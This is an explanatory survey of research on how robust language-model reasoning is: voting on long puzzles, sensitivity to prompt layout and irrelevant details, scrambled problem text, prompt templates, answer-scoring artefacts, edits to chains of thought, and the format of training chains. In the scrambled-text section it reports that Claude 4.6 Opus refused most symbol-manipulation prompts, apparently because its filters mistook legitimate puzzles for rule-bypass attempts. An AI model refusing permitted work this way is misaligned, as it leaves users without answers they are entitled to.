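In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) carried out most of this experiment. They gave four reasoning models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2, the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The models then either wrote the whole solution at once, wrote as much as they could before a restart, or made one move per answer. One move per answer generally worked best, but GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on the largest puzzles.

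Voting helps with random slips but not with consistent mistakes. Suppose a model gets a move wrong with probability e, always in the same way, and we keep asking until one answer is k votes ahead. The wrong answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − e) / e)ᵏ).

If e is 8% and k is 3, the wrong answer wins 0.07% of the time, and a larger k makes that chance negligible. If e is 60%, the wrong answer wins 77% of the time with k = 3 and 98% with k = 10.

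On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate on any single move was at most 8%, even with 12 discs. Voting can remove occasional errors like these. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used voting, with one move per call, to solve the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. This is a success for the system around the model, since no single chain of thought had to cover more than one move.

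In Checker Jumping, by contrast, most moves were almost always right, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time on large puzzles. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the whole puzzle.

| N | Moves | One move per answer, with voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
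| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

Accumulating errors can't explain why 288 moves were easier than 255. Each model misapplied the strategy in particular positions, which differed between models. When the votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé used lookahead. They had GPT-5.2 predict eight moves from the current position and from the previous one, then took a vote on the results. This usually corrected the mistake, so the model had at least some grasp of the procedure but applied it unreliably, much as GPT-4 did with addition in base 9.

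GPT-5.2 clearly got further than the models in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which failed at 24 moves of Checker Jumping. It is less clear how much of the gain is due to better models, because GPT-5.2 also had the best strategy in its prompt and a program that kept track of the position.

*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) separates finding a mathematical method from carrying it out by giving models a sketch of the solution. With the sketch, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 attempts within one block of reasoning and 168 within eight. Anthropic's Opus completed 113 within one block and 153 within eight. Longer reasoning helped Opus carry out a known plan, while GPT-5.5 had little left to gain there and was limited mainly by finding the plan.

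## Does rewording a problem change the answer?

In 2023 and 2024, rewording a problem often changed a language model's answer, and sometimes changing a colon or capital letter was enough. The best models of early 2026 handle rewording much better, and even scrambled text, though smaller open models still fail on scrambled text. Some of the reported sensitivity is due to chance, and some comes from how researchers extracted and scored the answers.

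The table rewrites a school problem from *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024).

| Change | Problem | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many kiwis does he have? | 190 |
| Names | Amina picks 44 plums on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday she picks twice as many as on Friday. How many plums does she have? | 190 |
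| Numbers | Oliver picks 31 kiwis on Friday and 40 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many kiwis does he have? | 133 |
| Order | On Sunday, Oliver picks twice as many kiwis as on Friday. He picked 58 on Saturday and 44 on Friday. How many kiwis does he have? | 190 |
| Irrelevant detail | The original, plus: "Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average." | 190 |
| Layout | PROBLEM - (the original) ANSWER - | 190 |
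| Language | Oliver pflückt am Freitag 44 Kiwis und am Samstag 58. Am Sonntag pflückt er doppelt so viele wie am Freitag. Wie viele Kiwis hat er? | 190 |
| Instruction | The original, plus: "Reply with the number only." | 190 |
| Chat template | The original, between markers that show where the user's message starts and ends | 190 |

New numbers change the answer, so they are not strictly a style shift, but the steps stay the same. GSM-Symbolic is in English, so it doesn't test translation or dialect. All these changes are to the prompt. (The next section covers changes to the model's own reasoning.)

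### Colons, capitals and spaces

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the effect of layout alone. They used 53 tasks in which the model picks one of a few fixed answers, such as the kind of stereotype in a passage. A program varied the capitalisation, the spacing, the punctuation after each label and the numbering of the options. The wording stayed the same, as did the demonstrations and their order.

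For each task, they tried ten layouts and recorded the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points. Several tasks had gaps of more than 70 points, and the largest was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5, which they tested with 320 layouts per task, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more demonstrations and fine-tuning on instructions did not remove the problem. (A later section discusses preference-tuned models.)

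A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the choice of layout could change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least two points under a different layout. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

However, the models in this experiment chose an answer without writing a chain of thought. The results are good evidence that researchers should test more than one layout, but they don't show that written reasoning depends on layout to the same extent.

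### How large does a difference have to be?

Suppose a model solves 70 out of 100 problems. The standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. On another 100 problems of the same kind, the model could easily score anywhere between 61% and 79%. If it scores 66% on them with a different layout, we have learned almost nothing about how the layout affects its score.

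Testing both layouts on the same problems is more precise, because only the answers that change affect the comparison. Suppose the number of right answers falls from 70 to 65. If 15 right answers became wrong and 10 wrong answers became right, the net loss of 5 is no larger than the typical chance difference for 25 changed answers, which is √25 = 5. If 5 right answers became wrong and no other answers changed, the evidence for a real effect is stronger, though still not conclusive.

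Reporting the gap between the best and worst of many layouts makes the effect of layout look larger than it is. If ten layouts are equally good and we test each on its own 100 problems, the gap will average about 14 points. With 1,000 problems each, it will average about 4.5 points. Sclar and colleagues used 1,000 test items per task, but to save computation, their search method didn't try every layout on every item. Chance could therefore account for part of a typical gap of 7.5 points, but not for gaps of 70 points.

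### New names, new numbers and a misleading detail

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions, with eight demonstrations in each prompt.

The gap between scores on the best and worst sets was over 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. This variation is no larger than we should expect by chance with only 100 questions in each set. Gemma2-9B averaged 79.1%. If each answer had a 79.1% chance of being right, its scores would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and the actual figure was 3.0. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat the variation as a sign of fragile reasoning, because every version of a question needs the same steps. It does show that the models solved some versions of a question and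 failed on others, which a reliable solver would not do.

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 GSM8K questions was in the upper part of the range of scores on the altered sets. Changing the numbers lowered average accuracy more than changing only the names, which had little effect. Contamination would explain this pattern, since a model trained on a GSM8K question may have memorised its answer.

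It is unclear whether the drops are statistically significant. The test that Mirzadeh and colleagues used treats the score on the original questions as exact, though that score also comes from only 100 questions. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected that comparing two datasets needs a different test. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not significant under that test's assumptions.

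The effect of an irrelevant detail is far too large for this dispute to matter. The table gives percentage accuracy for six of the models, the last two of which are OpenAI's first reasoning models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant conditions | One irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
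| Llama3-8B, instruction-tuned | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In the kiwi problem, o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The question's extra length can't be the main reason for such mistakes. GPT-4o scored 32 points lower on questions with one irrelevant detail than on questions with new names and numbers, but only 7 points lower on questions with two extra conditions that affected the answer.

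One objection is that some of the added details arguably change the question. In one problem, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models left the donated items out of the calculation, and a pupil might do the same, because a condition that starts with "if" usually matters in school problems. But other problems have only one sensible reading. In one, Liam buys school supplies, and the question is what he should pay now, given today's prices. The problem also mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off the total.

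I think the failure was mostly real for the models of 2024, although the size of the drop probably overstates it. If unclear wording were the main cause, showing the models that irrelevant details don't matter should have helped. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried this with eight worked examples, each containing an irrelevant detail that the solution didn't use. Llama3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant detail, made little difference to some models but helped some weaker ones considerably.

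### Can newer models solve a problem in scrambled text?

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tested much harsher changes on more recent models. They took the problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, and altered the text in 13 ways:

| Kind of change | What happens to the text |
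|---|---|
| Odd wording (3) | "Not not" appears before numbers and adjectives; words swap with their opposites; or labels surround words, as in "3(morning)" |
| Two problems mixed together (3) | The lines, words or letters of the problem alternate with those of another problem |
| Reversal (3) | The sentences, the words, or the letters within each word appear in reverse order |
| Grids (4) | The letters run in a zigzag across several rows, around a rectangle, back and forth along rows, or down and up columns |

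A person with pen and paper could undo every change. The prompt explained the change in plain English and told the model to recover the original problem before solving it, except for "not not", which needs no decoding. The models made 8 or 16 attempts at each problem and could write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt.

The average fall in accuracy across the 13 changes was 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open models did much worse. Accuracy fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and by 53% for Nvidia's Nemotron-7B. (The other open models were Nemotron-32B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.)

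Claude 4.6 Opus fell by 52%, but for a different reason. It refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its rules. Such refusals would be a serious fault for a user who needs an answer, but they don't measure how well Claude reasons.

All the models stayed fairly accurate when the wording was odd, but the open models did worse when the text was reversed or arranged in a grid. Many of these failures must come from difficulty reading the text. Scattering the letters of a word replaces a familiar token with a series of unfamiliar ones. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from the extra work of recovering the text or from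 the effect of that work on later steps. Qwen3 solved 16% with rows and about 1% with columns. It solved none when letters from two problems alternated or when the text ran in a zigzag.

Some models also wrote long responses without solving the problems. On problems whose text was arranged around a rectangle, Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens per attempt and solved none. Some attempts may have hit the 32,000-token limit before the model started on the mathematics.

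To isolate failures of reasoning, Golikov and colleagues gave the models several unscrambled problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models did worse on a problem when they had to solve others first, and difficulty reading the text can't explain that. The proprietary models were less affected. In the open models whose attention the researchers measured, the middle and later layers directed between 10% and 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while the models solved the last one. This fits the idea that earlier working interferes with later reasoning, but it doesn't show that attention to the earlier problems caused the errors.

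Golikov and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is often overfitted to standard presentation. For the grids, a simpler explanation is that the weaker models couldn't decode the text, and that failure wouldn't show that they are bad at mathematics. GPT-5.4's small losses are better evidence, because its reasoning survived changes far larger than an ordinary rewording. But we still can't tell from them how it would handle the kiwi problem, where the model has to judge for itself what is irrelevant, because the prompt for the mixed texts stated which problem to ignore.

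### A template that lowered a score to zero

The largest effect of a prompt on mathematics scores appears in base models. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model made by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without supervised fine-tuning. Before any reinforcement learning, they gave two base models from Alibaba's Qwen family the same questions in different templates. The table gives the average percentage score on five mathematics benchmarks.

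| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four demonstrations | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

The Qwen template adds speaker markers and an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks and then answers, with tags around each part. Neither template contains any mathematical information.

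A template can still change the result because a base model continues whatever text it gets, including the template. The template affects what kind of text the model is likely to produce, such as a worked solution, more dialogue or further questions. Qwen's developers included question-and-answer pairs in the pretraining data of these models. Liu and colleagues could not inspect the data, but they hypothesise that the pairs may have appeared as plain text, with the answer directly after the question. If so, a bare question is in distribution for these models, and adding a template is a style shift.

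Llama and DeepSeek base models showed the opposite pattern and were more likely to answer a question when it came in the R1 template. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3's base model often continued the question instead of answering it. So no way of presenting a question to a base model is neutral, even leaving out the template.

When Liu and colleagues tested the 7B model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it scored 69% with the question alone and 0% with the R1 template. The model still had its mathematical ability, but with the template its output probably didn't contain an answer the grader could use.

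The experiments with reinforcement learning support this interpretation. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with each template, and with suitable training questions its average score always reached about 40%. Measured from the R1 template's starting point, that is a gain of about 32 points. Measured from the bare question, it is about 7. Most of the larger gain therefore only restored what the model could already do before anyone added the template. (A later section asks what reinforcement learning adds beyond this.)

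*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that templates also significantly change the scores of the Qwen2.5-32B base model, which is much larger than these two models. Training on many templates is one possible remedy. *PrAg-PO* (2026) used 13 templates to train two small Qwen models, much as the K2 Team varied the layout of conversations in pretraining.

### Is the scoring at fault?

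Researchers usually use a program to extract the final answer from a model's text. If a new format makes the model write "The total is 190 kiwis" instead of putting 190 in a box, the program may mark a correct answer as wrong. The reported sensitivity to format would then come from the scoring rather than the model's reasoning.

According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Qwen's mathematics models often repeat themselves at the end of a response, which can prevent the grader from finding the final answer. This happened in about 40% of the 1.5B model's responses on MATH500 and 20% of the 7B model's, compared with about 2% for a small Llama model. One solved example in the prompt raised the 7B model's score from 51% to 75% without any training.

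Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested the objection more directly by scoring the same responses in two ways. They gave seven open models the same questions with no added instruction, with an instruction to reason step by step, or with worked examples. The strict score counted an answer only if it appeared in the required form. For diagnosis, a more lenient program searched the whole response for a likely answer. The table shows the results for Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning with no added instruction.

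| Benchmark | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.2% | 45.4% |
| MATH, levels 1 to 3 (easier competition problems) | 3.8% | 45.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) | 30.3% | 84.9% |

On GSM8K, the strict program found no answer in 96% of the responses. Anyone who saw only the strict score would conclude that a reasoning model can't do school mathematics. The lenient score isn't fully reliable either, because a search of the whole response can pick up a number the model mentioned in passing.

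Phi-4-Reasoning also probably ran out of tokens before finishing most of its GSM8K responses. Manik and Wang limited each response to 512 tokens, and the model's responses averaged around 2,000 characters, which is roughly 500 tokens. A limit this short puts any model with a long chain of thought at a disadvantage, so neither score is a fair measure of Phi-4-Reasoning's mathematical ability.

The instruction to give only an answer also had a large effect. On ARC-Challenge, Manik and Wang compared it with an instruction that allowed a few short steps and asked for the answer on a separate last line. Average accuracy for four models rose from 58% to 89% with strict scoring, and from 73% to 92% when a different program extracted the answers. The change in extraction reduced the gain from 31 points to 19, and much of the remaining gain probably comes from letting the models write out steps.

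The three prompting strategies changed individual scores more than they changed the overall ranking. The table compares two of Google's Gemma 4 models on 238 problems from each benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | No added instruction | Step by step | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, GSM8K | 79.4% | 78.2% | 68.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, MATH levels 1 to 3 | 69.3% | 64.3% | 57.1% |
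| Gemma-4-E4B, GSM8K | 79.0% | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, MATH levels 1 to 3 | 63.0% | 66.8% | 69.3% |

Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so most of the differences for the smaller model could be noise. The larger model's 12-point fall on MATH is less likely to be. Still, the order of the seven models, averaged over four benchmarks, was almost the same under each strategy, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.96, where 1 means an identical order.

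Scoring can't fully explain the gaps between layouts. Sclar and colleagues avoided having to find an answer in the text by checking whether the model gave the correct option a higher probability than the others, and the gaps were still large. They were even larger when the researchers scored what the model wrote, partly because some layouts led it to write something that wasn't one of the options. Comparing probabilities has its own weakness, since the most probable of the listed options may not be what the model would have written.

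A benchmark's layout can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Manik and Wang first prepared a version of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, in which option A was the correct answer to all 500 questions. Phi-4-Reasoning scored 99.6% on a sample of them without added instructions. After they shuffled the options and corrected the prompt and the scoring program, the model scored 10% on the full set, less than the 24% it would have got by always choosing A.

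## Does the style of the reasoning itself matter?

The style of a chain of thought affects the answers of some reasoning models but hardly affects others. Rewriting the start of a chain in more confident prose lowered the scores of several open models, even when the content barely changed. One explanation is that confident prose makes a model less likely to check its own work, but this fits only part of the evidence. The form of the chains used in training can have much larger effects, mainly because it determines what information each step contains.

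### Editing a chain before the model has finished it

The studies in the previous section changed the user's prompt but did not edit the model's reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the chains of thought of nine open reasoning models. They used only problems that all nine models had already solved: 600 from mathematics competitions, 231 from science and 326 from logic. They cut each chain off at one of five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through, and made one of seven edits. The model then wrote eight continuations from the edited text.

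One of the problems asks for a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the original. The answer is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. The table shows the edits, with examples for this problem.

| Edit | What it does to the chain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step | Adds a step by another model | The new number is 500 + 10a + b |
| Paraphrase | Rewrites everything so far in other words | Calls the number N and drops the hesitations |
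| Random characters | Scatters symbols through the last step | Unreadable text |
| Unrelated text | Replaces the last step with a Wikipedia paragraph | Slavery and the US Constitution |
| Wrong step | Adds a step meant to be false | See below |
| False fact | Adds an invented mathematical rule | Nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front |
| Unrelated chain | Replaces the last step with the start of another chain | Bias in machine learning |

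The models usually recovered. After the paragraph on slavery, for example, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to it. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues also inserted five wrong steps into a single chain, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. Alibaba's QwQ-32B still got 99% of its answers right. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 63% right after one wrong step and 46% after five.

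These results probably overstate how well the models handle false steps, because another language model wrote the false steps and not all of them were actually false. The paper's example of a wrong step correctly states that the new number is 500 plus the original, which is 12 less than nine times the original.

Still, reasoning models are better than older ones at finding mistakes, which self-correction requires. When asked to find the first mistake in a piece of multistep arithmetic, QwQ-32B succeeded 90% of the time and GPT-4 44%. For word sorting, the figures were 53% and 35%.

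Paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss, although it was meant to be harmless. The table gives scores on the mathematics problems after an edit one tenth of the way through the chain, where 100 means the model always recovered. The last column gives the change in chain length after a paraphrase, averaged over all five points. The R1-Distill models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the chains of its larger model R1.

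| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | Paraphrase | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1 | 81.6 | 79.1 | −37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 96.8 | 86.3 | −60% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3 | 91.7 | 77.9 | −61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0 | 98.8 | 81.3 | −62% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8 | 97.5 | 83.2 | −35% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3 | 99.1 | 80.4 | +238% |
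| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 91.9 | 93.8 | 91.3 | +331% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.5 | −22% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.1 | −44% |

Six models scored between 6 and 19 points lower after a paraphrase than after a correct step from another model. The other three scored about the same in both cases. Some models did worse after other edits than after a paraphrase. EXAONE scored 49 after the start of an unrelated chain, and QwQ scored 85 after the Wikipedia paragraph.

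### Does doubt help models recover?

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" partway through a chain. Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to count sentences that express doubt about the earlier reasoning, and its judgements agreed well with those of four people. In unedited chains, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose after the other edits, especially after noise and false steps, and returned to normal within about five sentences.

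The models' performance fell after their chain of thought was paraphrased. In the number problem, the original chain includes a question about whether there might be a simpler way, while the paraphrase states the simpler way and applies it. Only 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, and the share was similar, at 7.6%, in what the models wrote next, as one would expect from programs that predict how a text continues. Von Recum and colleagues argue that a model writing in this confident style checks less, stops sooner and misses more of its mistakes.

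They tested the role of doubt by adding the word "Wait" after each edit on the logic problems. If a lack of doubt were the main cause of the loss from paraphrasing, "Wait" should have helped most after a paraphrase. It helped much more after the start of an unrelated chain, where it raised the average score by 20.5 points, compared with 3.0 points after an early paraphrase and less after later ones.

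This doesn't refute the explanation, because a single word may not be enough to change the style of the whole continuation. Paraphrasing also did less damage in logic than in mathematics, so there was less to recover. Repeating the test on the mathematics problems would be more informative.

Stopping early can't be the whole reason for the loss. Nemotron's chains more than tripled in length after a paraphrase, yet its score fell by 19 points. QwQ's chains became much shorter, but its score hardly moved. Phi-4's chains became several times longer after every kind of edit, so its figure is weak evidence about the effect of paraphrasing.

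The shortening may also be smaller than it looks. Von Recum and colleagues subtracted the inserted text before comparing lengths, but a paraphrase replaces all the text before the cut. If they subtracted all of that, even a model that continued exactly as before would appear to have shortened its chain by half on average.

Paraphrasing also differs from the other edits in ways unrelated to doubt. It rewrites the whole chain so far, while the others change or add one step, and it can lose information. GPT-5.1, acting as judge, found that 7 of 100 paraphrases from the mathematics problems were not equivalent to the originals. Even if all such paraphrases led to wrong answers, they would account for less than half of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's 18-point loss. That model scored 81 when the paraphrase covered the first tenth of the chain and 97 when it covered nine tenths. Lost information should have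 done more harm as the paraphrase got longer, although the model also had less of the problem left to solve.

Another experiment suggests that text written by a different model is not harmful in itself. R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 93.8 when it continued a chain that QwQ had started, against 94.0 on its own chains. But these models all write in a similarly hesitant style, whereas the paraphrases came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. Either the paraphrases' lack of doubt or their unfamiliar style could have caused the loss.

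Unfamiliarity might also explain why paraphrasing hurt some models much more than others. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 16 points after an early paraphrase, while QwQ-32B, which is the same size, lost almost none. All five R1-Distill models did worse after a paraphrase. Perhaps because they learned to reason by imitating R1, they check their work reliably only when the text so far resembles R1's. This is only a hypothesis, because DeepSeek and Alibaba used different training data, and Nemotron, which is not an R1-Distill model, lost the most.

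All nine models are open and have at most 32 billion parameters, and the paraphrase did not affect three of them. The best current models may not be sensitive to it either.

### When does a wrong step change the answer?

If a model gets the right answer despite a false step, it may have corrected the mistake, or it may never have relied on that step. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tried to separate these cases. They call a chain load-bearing if a false step in it changes the answer, and decorative if it doesn't.

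They took problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The problems came from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of harder reasoning tasks). The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer.

| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
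|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Without corruption, Gemma solved 87% of GSM8K, 75% of MMLU and 58% of BIG-Bench Hard. It was therefore more likely to follow a false step on the benchmarks where this accuracy was lower.

The comparison is not quite fair, because Jia and Mu changed numbers on GSM8K but inserted false claims on the other two benchmarks. They therefore also inserted false claims on GSM8K, which led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, and changed numbers in the multistep arithmetic of BIG-Bench Hard, which led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time. Within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of edit are constant, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for general facts about the world. The difficulty of the task matters more than the kind of edit.

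The figure of 41% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two people independently checked a sample of the results and found that the scoring program had sometimes misread correct answers as wrong. In the randomly drawn part of that sample, they found that the false step caused wrong answers in 0% of cases on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, where the program had counted 44%. The rate still rises across the three benchmarks, but less steeply.

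The R1-Distill model followed far fewer false steps than Llama. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of checking that comes from training on reasoning. However, they corrupted the solution that this model writes after its long chain of thought, not the chain itself. If the long chain was still in its context, the model could have found the correct values there. The result can't show how the model handles errors while it is still working on a problem.

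The word "decorative" may also mislead. In 94.5% of cases on GSM8K, Gemma reached the right answer without mentioning the error. It may have recalculated the value from the question in later steps, in which case those steps helped produce the answer. Other evidence suggests that models need steps on this benchmark. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, did much worse on it after Liang and colleagues trained it to answer without steps. Jia and Mu's test shows that one false step did not determine the answer, but it does not show that the model could have reached the answer without writing any steps.

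For anyone checking a model's answer by reading its chain of thought, an error in the chain is weak evidence of a wrong answer when the problem is easy. It is stronger evidence when the problem is hard, though the model may reach its answer before anyone can step in.

### Whose mistake is it?

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) found in *Fragile Thoughts* that false steps did far more damage on the same benchmark. They gave 13 models the beginning of a GSM8K solution and asked for the rest, using 100 problems for each of five kinds of corruption. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the uncorrupted version of the same solution.

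| Model | False arithmetic | Changed unit | False claim by the problem's author | Missing steps | Irrelevant remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −7 | −17 | −3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −20 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| GPT 5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

With only 100 problems per test, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the effect of false arithmetic on the smaller models is much too large to be. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, received a solution that gave 42 + 14 as 54, halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled a similar error a typo and recalculated.

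Llama 3.1 8B answered wrongly in 12% of Jia and Mu's GSM8K cases but in 39% of Aravindan and Kejriwal's cases with false arithmetic. The most likely reason is that Jia and Mu put the error into the model's own chain, while Aravindan and Kejriwal put it into the benchmark's reference solution and asked the model to complete that solution. A request to finish a solution suggests that the part already written is correct, so a model that follows instructions closely may build on it without checking. Whether a step is decorative therefore depends on how the text is presented as well as on the difficulty of the problem.

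Two of the columns relate more directly to style. Changing a unit keeps the mathematics correct but expresses it differently, such as giving a jogging time as 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes. Some models then gave their final answer in the wrong unit. Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution because many questions don't specify a unit, so some of these losses may come from the scoring.

The irrelevant remarks hardly mattered, whereas an irrelevant detail in the kiwi problem had a large effect. The two tests are very different. In the example that Aravindan and Kejriwal give, the padded solution still contains the final answer, that Rachel is 19 years old, so a model that finds it there doesn't have to decide which facts are relevant. The result shows little more than that padding doesn't make models lose an answer they already have.

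### Learning from the form of training examples

The style of a chain can also matter when a model learns from worked solutions. Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, fine-tuned the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, on different kinds of chain for the same task, which was to guide a player across a square map to a treasure without falling into a lake. The training set had 1,000 maps, from 3×3 to 6×6 squares, and the treasure was never more than five rows or columns from the start.

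The chains came in several formats:

- A description explains each choice in words, for example that the treasure is above but a lake is in the way, so the player will go left.
- Coordinates list the positions of the player, the treasure and the lakes after each move.
- The combined format gives a description and then the coordinates.
- A search trace follows A*, a standard algorithm for finding paths. It lists the squares still to explore and those already explored, and is certain to find a route if there is one.

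The table shows the percentage of maps each model solved. The input gave the map as coordinates every time.

| Chain in training | Familiar map sizes | Larger maps | Larger maps with distant goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 60 | 7 |
| Description | 91 | 59 | 9 |
| Coordinates | 93 | 88 | 75 |
| Coordinates and description | 95 | 92 | 83 |
| A* search | 98 | 89 | 74 |

All five models looked competent on maps of familiar sizes. On maps with distant goals, the model that had learned to describe its moves did hardly better than one that wrote no steps, while the model using the combined format solved 83%. Testing only on familiar sizes would have hidden most of this difference.

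These formats differ in more than style, though. The coordinates give the player's position after each move, while the description leaves the model to work it out from all the earlier moves. This difference probably explains most of the gap between 9% and 75%, and it agrees with the theory that each written state must contain what the next step needs.

Comparing coordinates with a grid of characters comes closer to isolating the effect of notation. The grid gives the same information about the positions of the player, the treasure and the lakes, but as symbols arranged in rows. The model solved 19% of the maps with distant goals when both the map and the chain used the grid, and 75% when both used coordinates. Notation therefore clearly matters here, although the experiment changed the input as well as the chain. Coordinates may be easier to work with because a move changes one number by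 one, whereas in a grid the model has to find the right place in a string of symbols and rewrite it.

The content of training chains, by contrast, need not be perfect. In Liang and colleagues' experiment with Greek letters, damaging a fifth of the training steps did not lower seven-step accuracy, presumably because the model could still learn from the rest what a step should contain. If every step leaves out the player's position, however, the model never learns to record it.

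Training on more varied solutions also helped. When Neuhaus and colleagues added all the shortest routes for each of the 1,000 training maps, the combined format improved from 83% to 91% on larger maps with distant goals. In a separate test where every map was 10×10 and only the distance was new, the same format improved from 55% to 85%.

The best format varied by model. The table shows results for three newer Qwen3.5 models on larger maps with distant goals.

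| Model | Before fine-tuning | Coordinates | Coordinates and description | A* search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 15 | 50 | 66 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 78 | 61 | 50 | 83 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 26 | 90 | 87 | 88 |

Adding descriptions helped the smallest model but not the other two. The 2B model could already solve 78% of these maps, and training on coordinates lowered its score to 61%. So a chain format that teaches one model a skill can replace a better method that another model already has, at least when the training covers only small maps.

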